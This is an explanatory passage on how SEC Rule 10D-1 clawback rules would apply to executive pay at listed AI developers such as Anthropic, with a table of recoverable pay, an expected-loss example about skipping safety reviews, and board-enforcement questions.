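Rule 10D-1 will apply to AI developers that list their shares in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that the company has applied to list on Nasdaq. It also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance requirements but not from the clawback requirement.

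The rule would cover much less of an AI executive's pay than it might seem, since it excludes shares that vest simply because someone stays in the job or meets a non-financial goal, as Crowe's *Accounting restatement* explains:

| Pay at a listed AI developer | Recoverable under Rule 10D-1? |
|---|---|
| Bonus for reaching a revenue target, if the company later corrects its revenue | Yes, the excess |
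| Shares awarded for a rise in the share price, if the company restates its accounts | Yes, based on an estimate |
| Shares that vest after four years of employment | No |
| Bonus for launching a model by a certain date | No |
| Bonus for reaching a number of weekly users | No |
| Any bonus after a falsified safety test, if the accounts are correct | No |

A serious accident could still lead to a restatement, for example if executives had hidden a large legal liability that belonged in the accounts. But the company would be recovering pay because of the missing liability, not the accident, and could recover only pay that depended on the accounts. Executives who still held shares would also lose money if an accident reduced the share price.

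Companies may adopt stricter policies than the rule requires, so an AI developer could make executives forfeit pay for bypassing its safety framework. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes something close to this. He wants boards to set clear consequences for managers who override a safeguard without permission, and to record before the release who authorised an override and why. He also suggests that finance chiefs work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay.

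The last suggestion may be the most useful, because a forfeiture policy can't do much if every executive loses a bonus when a launch slips. Suppose an executive would lose a $500,000 bonus by delaying a model, but would face only a 2% chance of losing $10 million by skipping a required review. Her expected loss from skipping the review is $200,000. The company could make the forfeiture larger or more likely, but it would be cheaper to let her keep the bonus despite the delay.

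Someone also has to enforce the policy. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will be able to elect most of the board, which gives the directors some independence from the executives whose pay they might have to cancel. Outside shareholders will have less influence. According to Sharma, they can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. On most other matters, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes.

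Tying pay to a safety framework could also give an AI developer's leaders more reason to loosen it before a difficult launch, since they can rewrite the framework themselves and could lose millions of dollars for breaking it. A board could reduce that temptation by judging each launch against the framework in force six months earlier.
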